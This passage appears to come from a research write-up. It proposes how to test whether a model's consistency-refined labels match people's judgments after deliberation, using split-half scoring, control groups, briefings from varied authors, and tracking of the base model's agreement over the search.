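Some verdicts will change at random, so the researchers should choose the changed pairs using half of the participants and score the labels against the other half. They also need a control group that answers twice without new information or discussion. Deliberation also has biases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Different groups should therefore get briefings from different authors. If the final verdict on a pair depends on who wrote the briefing, there may be no single answer that people would reach on reflection.

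A high score on the changed pairs wouldn't show that consistency was responsible, because the model might have taken the delivery costs into account without it. To check this, the researchers should also score the base model's labels before the search begins and at several points during it. If the hopeful argument is right, agreement with the later verdicts should rise as the labels become more coherent. This seems most likely for pairs where people changed their minds because of a fact the model can work out, and least likely where they reconsidered what they wanted.
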